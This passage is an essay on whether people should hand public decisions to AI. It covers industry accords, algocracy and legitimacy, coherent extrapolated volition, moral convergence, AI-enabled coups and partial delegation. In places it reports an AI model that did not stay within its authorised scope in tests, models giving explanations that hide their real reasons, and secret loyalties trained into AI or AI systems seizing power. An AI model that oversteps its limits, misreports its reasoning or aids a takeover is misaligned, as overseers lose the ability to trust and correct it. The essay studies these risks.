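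Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted the one step that would not let a rival get ahead.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors may find unsafe systems, but audits don't limit how quickly companies build new ones or how many decisions customers hand over to AI. In November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new general systems within ten days of one another. They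 might have released them even sooner without the accord, but there was no visible sign that they had agreed on a pace.

Companies have sometimes slowed down voluntarily. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused some of its training twice and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. This shows that a leading company will give up some speed to keep control while its rivals continue. But OpenAI stopped because its systems had misbehaved. With aligned systems, it would not have that reason to stop, and the pressure to delegate would remain.

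An agreement to keep decisions with people may be easier to reach than one on the pace of research. Within its borders, a country can require human approval for court sentences or the use of weapons, and its courts can punish anyone who breaks the rule. Such rules work well where foreign competition is weak, as in sentencing, but badly for weapons and finance, where a country that decides more slowly could lose a war or see its banks lose customers.

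### What would tell the two views apart?

Employment figures won't settle this question soon, because both views are consistent with people continuing to work for years. Kulveit and colleagues show one projection in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task, so good wages today are only weak evidence against their argument.

| What to observe | If competition is taking decisions away | If AI is a normal technology |
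|---|---|---|
| Companies that require human approval | They lose business to those that don't | They keep up, because they avoid costly failures |
| Attention to each important decision | It falls as decisions multiply | It holds up, as more staff move into control |
| Governments that rely less on taxing wages | They respond less to voters | They respond as much as before |
| Rules that follow a serious failure | Companies and states soon weaken them | They last, as circuit breakers have |

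There is already some evidence on attention. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI wrote more of them, which fits the first view. But engineers did not have to undo more of the changes, so the company may have dropped only reviews it didn't need.

AI adoption is moving much faster in some organizations than in others. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, although people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Across all American firms, the share using AI rose only from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be in doubt if hospitals, banks and ministries began to change as fast as Anthropic. Kulveit and colleagues' view would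 be in doubt if, ten years after AI became reliable enough to run those institutions, people still made the main decisions even though no laws forced every competitor to let them.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Governments could also test whether they can still take decisions back from AI. A health ministry might run one region without its AI system for a week each year and record the cost. If the cost rose from £1 million in the first year to £20 million in the fifth, ministers would still have the right to switch the system off, but would find it much harder to do so.

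## Should people keep decisions that an aligned system would make better?

A government that can still take decisions back from its AI systems has to decide whether it should. Even if the systems are aligned and make better decisions than ministers do, people might have two reasons to keep deciding for themselves.

One reason for people to keep these decisions is that human government may give better results. Rulers who can lose an election have to pay attention to voters' suffering, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that no working democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Another reason is that governing oneself may be valuable whatever the results. For example, a woman has the right to choose her own husband even if a computer could find her a happier match.

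The first reason weakens as AI improves. If a system decides better than ministers and already aims at people's welfare, it doesn't need the threat of an election. Judged by results, people should then keep decisions only where they can't be sure that the system is aligned. The second reason would remain even if everybody agreed that the system made better decisions.

### Algocracy and legitimacy

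In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher examines government by algorithm, or "algocracy", in which computer programs organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part. This can happen without a machine seizing power, even if officials still sign every order.

A state can force people to obey, so it needs legitimacy, meaning a right to that power. Some philosophers think legitimacy depends only on results, and others only on a fair procedure. Danaher thinks both matter, because a court should not abuse witnesses even when this would make its verdicts more accurate, and people should not have to accept a respectful process that plainly leads to disaster.

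He borrows his argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who asked why the people who know most about politics should not rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund replies that knowing better does not give anyone the right to command. A government must be able to justify its rule in terms that the people under it can accept. He thinks a legitimate procedure must also tend to do better than chance, because if fairness were enough, tossing a coin would qualify.

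Danaher puts algorithms in the place of Estlund's experts. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He compares this to Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software.

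He thinks people don't need to follow every calculation, but that knowing a system gets better results "shouldn't be enough". If a system chooses whose taxes to audit, people should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses.

### Three thousand lives and no explanation

Suppose a health ministry has enough vaccine for a tenth of the population. Under the officials' plan to vaccinate the oldest people first, 10,000 people would die. An AI system proposes a list of names that would reduce deaths to 7,000. Its forecasts have been right before, but nobody understands why it puts one seventy-year-old near the top and her neighbour near the bottom.

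By Danaher's standard, the neighbour has a serious complaint, because the state is denying her a vaccine and can't tell her why. But if the ministry rejects the list, 3,000 more people will die so that everyone can understand the rule, and their families could complain too. Danaher treats the loss of understanding as a harm to weigh against the benefits, so his view doesn't forbid the list, but he doesn't say how many saved lives would outweigh that harm.

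The ministry may not have to choose between these extremes. It could ask the system for the best rule that fits on one page, based perhaps on age, household size and occupation. If 7,400 people died under that rule, making it understandable would mean 400 extra deaths instead of 3,000. Parliament could also debate the aim in advance and vote to save as many lives as possible. People would then have chosen the aim, though the neighbour still wouldn't know why she was low on the list.

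Danaher's requirement applies to decisions that a state can impose. People accept some things they don't understand, such as anaesthetics, which surgeons used for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked. But a patient can refuse an anaesthetic, while the neighbour has no other ministry to turn to.

Human decisions can be hard to understand too, since an official may not notice her own prejudices. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated decisions could protect minorities from such bias, and suggests that the majority may prefer human officials because those officials favour the majority. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build the same bias into software. But he accepts that algorithms might be fairer as well as more accurate, so a concern for fair procedure doesn't always count against them. In a later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*,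 he argues that government by algorithm can both free people and enslave them.

Citizens could each have their own AI to explain the government's decisions. Danaher doubts that this would solve the problem, because most people would depend on someone else to build the AI, and taking its advice isn't the same as understanding. He wrote this before AI systems could explain themselves in ordinary language. Such explanations help only if they give the real reasons. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards choosing A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

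### The case for handing over

People have often governed badly. The Second World War killed some 70 million people. Smallpox killed about 300 million in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967 and ended the natural spread of the disease in less than 11 years. A campaign before the 1950s would have been harder, because no vaccine that could survive tropical heat was widely available. But much of the delay was due to politics and money, which better decisions could have changed. Refusing an aligned system's better decisions on principle would lead to more deaths, just as Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence would.

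In *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader would rather have an aligned system make the big decisions than "some corrupt/flawed group of human officials". The reader adds that ordinary people don't make those decisions anyway, "so what does it matter to me?" Voters together can remove a government, even though one vote among 50 million almost never changes a result. Handing the big decisions to an AI system could take that power from all voters at once.

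Someone would still have to say what the system should aim for. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

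The system would predict the volitions of everyone alive, including how people would influence each other as they learned, and act where those volitions agreed. Strong wishes would count for more than weak ones, unlike in a majority vote. If 60% of people slightly favoured a policy and 10% opposed it seven times as strongly, the opponents would outweigh the supporters by 70 to 60.

Yudkowsky also wants the system to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. It should be most cautious where a person's volition is hard to predict, contradicts itself or is far from what she thinks now. Suppose a crowd protests against closing schools. Their volition is close to their present view if they would change their minds after seeing a hospital forecast, and further away if they would need years of education first. If they could not understand the reasons, the system should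 block a plan for those reasons much more readily than it would carry one out.

Yudkowsky wants humankind to remain in charge of its future. He expects people's direct votes to count for more as their choices come closer to what they would want on reflection. Until then, the system would act on decisions that nobody had made. He warns people against treating each other this way, because they are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere with them for their own good. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it". He thinks an AI calls for different precautions, but the protesters might not see why they should accept such treatment from an AI when they would reject it from a friend.

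He wrote that the essay was already obsolete when he published it. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns that the idea is too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, and that such an AI should do limited tasks instead.

### Whose wishes count?

The Arbital proposal would give every living person equal weight. Animals and the dead would count only if the living, on reflection, wanted them to. A commenter on the page objects that other people will propose different weights. The rich might prefer weights based on present influence, and parents of large families might want future generations to count. Equal weights would greatly reduce the power of the researchers, investors and regulators involved, so choosing equal weights might not prevent a fight over the system.

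Equal weights could also lead to an atrocity if, for example, 90% of people, however well informed, would choose a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. Arbital suggests letting the people who contributed to the project accept or reject the result, with their volitions weighted by contribution. If they rejected it, the system would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare. If they rejected that too, it would shut down. This might prevent the atrocity, but only the system's builders would have a veto.

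The way the system settles disagreements matters too. Suppose it picks one person at random to decide everything if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people want to make everyone else suffer, and that this would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. For everyone else, a failed bargain would be worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off accepting a future worth 0 to them, so the 1% could demand almost everything. Arbital credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepts that it rules out this way of bargaining.

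### Would people agree if they knew more?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that better information would bring people close to full agreement. They argue that people now agree that health and wealth are good partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure above all might want a life of constant bliss, while someone who values achievement might find that life empty.

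People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are only 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty logic, but people would start with different values and might choose different advisers, so their views could still move apart.

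The spread of liberal values is weak evidence that reflection leads people to the same values, because power can spread values too. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups that suffered injustice have also driven much moral progress by speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds might be designed not to do. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that if there are no objective moral truths, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same values.

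Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this. The system would leave options open where people's wishes diverged, so the less people agreed on reflection, the more decisions they would keep. They could easily go on choosing their own pizza toppings, to use Arbital's example. But they would also have to settle shared questions, such as whether companies may create digital minds, and companies might create millions of these minds while people argued.

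### If people misjudged the system

A handover is much riskier if people can't undo it. Suppose that over 50 years, an aligned system would save 10,000 lives a year, while one that only seemed aligned would cause 100,000 deaths a year. If there is a 10% chance that people have misjudged the system, a permanent handover would on average save 450,000 lives and lose 500,000, a net loss of 50,000. If people could notice the mistake and take back control after two years, the average loss would fall to 20,000, and the handover would save 430,000 lives overall.

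Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future the system planned and answer only yes or no. The judge might block moral progress. An American judge in 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have rejected it because black and white people could marry. But the judge might also catch a terrible error in the system that could otherwise become permanent.

### Which people would be in control?

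An AI system can be aligned with only a handful of generals. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state. Plotters, like governments, depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to cooperate. In Moscow in 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI troops would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed them to.

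Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of government could replace officials and troops with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons. To reduce these dangers, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems.

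No such coup has happened, so the argument depends on what future systems will be able to do. If the argument is right, better alignment would not prevent the danger and could make it worse. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-Enabled Coups* wrote that if an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter also thought a coup would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use people to control it.

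If systems are trained to refuse unlawful orders, somebody still has to decide which orders are unlawful. Letting the system decide gives it a constitutional decision, while leaving the question to judges protects people only as far as the judges are independent. Handing decisions to a machine may also mean handing them to whoever controls it, which gives even people who care only about results a reason to keep elections and courts.

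### Handing over some decisions

People could delegate some decisions to AI systems and keep the rest. They would have to choose which ones to delegate and for how long, as well as which of the five arrangements described earlier to adopt.

A constitution could reserve some choices for people, such as going to war or changing the constitution itself. This would protect their power over the rules, including those on what AI may decide. But people would go on making worse decisions than an aligned system would, where mistakes do the most harm. The arrangement could also fail because a delay can be as hard to reverse as an action. If infections double every three days and parliament takes two weeks to vote on closing schools, there will be about 25 times as many infections by the time it decides.

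Yudkowsky sets a higher standard for acting than for preventing, which suggests a variation in which a system could delay an irreversible step, such as going to war, but never take one itself. This would protect people from rash decisions, but a country under attack might not survive a delay in its response.

Delegation could also expire unless people renew it. Similarly, the British Parliament must pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years, or the law that allows military discipline will lapse. If delegation to an AI system expired in the same way, the system could not keep its authority merely because nobody had got round to ending it.

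The drawback of expiry is that a good system might lapse by accident. If a divided parliament fails to renew the mandate one time in ten, a system that needs a vote every year has only a 35% chance of surviving a decade. With a vote every five years, the chance is 81%, but a bad system could also stay in charge for longer. Expiry would be no safeguard at all if renewal became a formality, or if the country could no longer manage without the system. Parliament is very unlikely to let military discipline lapse, and might find it just as hard to let an AI mandate lapse.

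A third option is to hand over decisions one field at a time, as systems prove reliable in each. This follows Yudkowsky's rule that people should trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. People would avoid relying on untested systems and would benefit early in fields where evidence comes quickly, but they would have to wait for the benefits in other fields.

That wait could be very long. If a system makes 300 decisions without a disaster, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions cause one. Orders for flu vaccine might provide that many decisions in a few years, but a country that considers going to war once a decade would need 3,000 years. A staged handover could fail if a system did well in ordinary cases and badly in a crisis. Yudkowsky also warns that parts people can trust separately may not be safe together. For example, a hospital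 system might send patients home early to free beds while a transport system put those patients on crowded buses. A good record also wouldn't satisfy Danaher, because it shows that a system works, not that people can understand its reasons.

MacAskill would put off the largest choices. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that people know too little about the best future to aim straight for it. If they committed permanently to their best guess, they might make its mistakes permanent too. An essay from Forethought compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do but knows that a good education will keep her options open. MacAskill calls a state of the world from which people could reach many good futures "viatopia". One version is the "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what kind of society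 they want.

Postponing irreversible steps, such as giving a superintelligence permanent control, protects people's ability to correct their mistakes and leaves later generations a say. A ministry could still let AI distribute vaccines in the meantime, since it could reverse that arrangement. The drawback is that the postponed steps might save lives.

Reflection might also end without agreement. A *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who would welcome a worthy successor to humanity. The two groups might compromise, but people and their successors can't both govern a single world for ever.

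Keeping options open could fail much sooner if one country or company decided not to wait. Preventing that would require an authority strong enough to stop anyone from acting alone, and a small group could try to take control of it.
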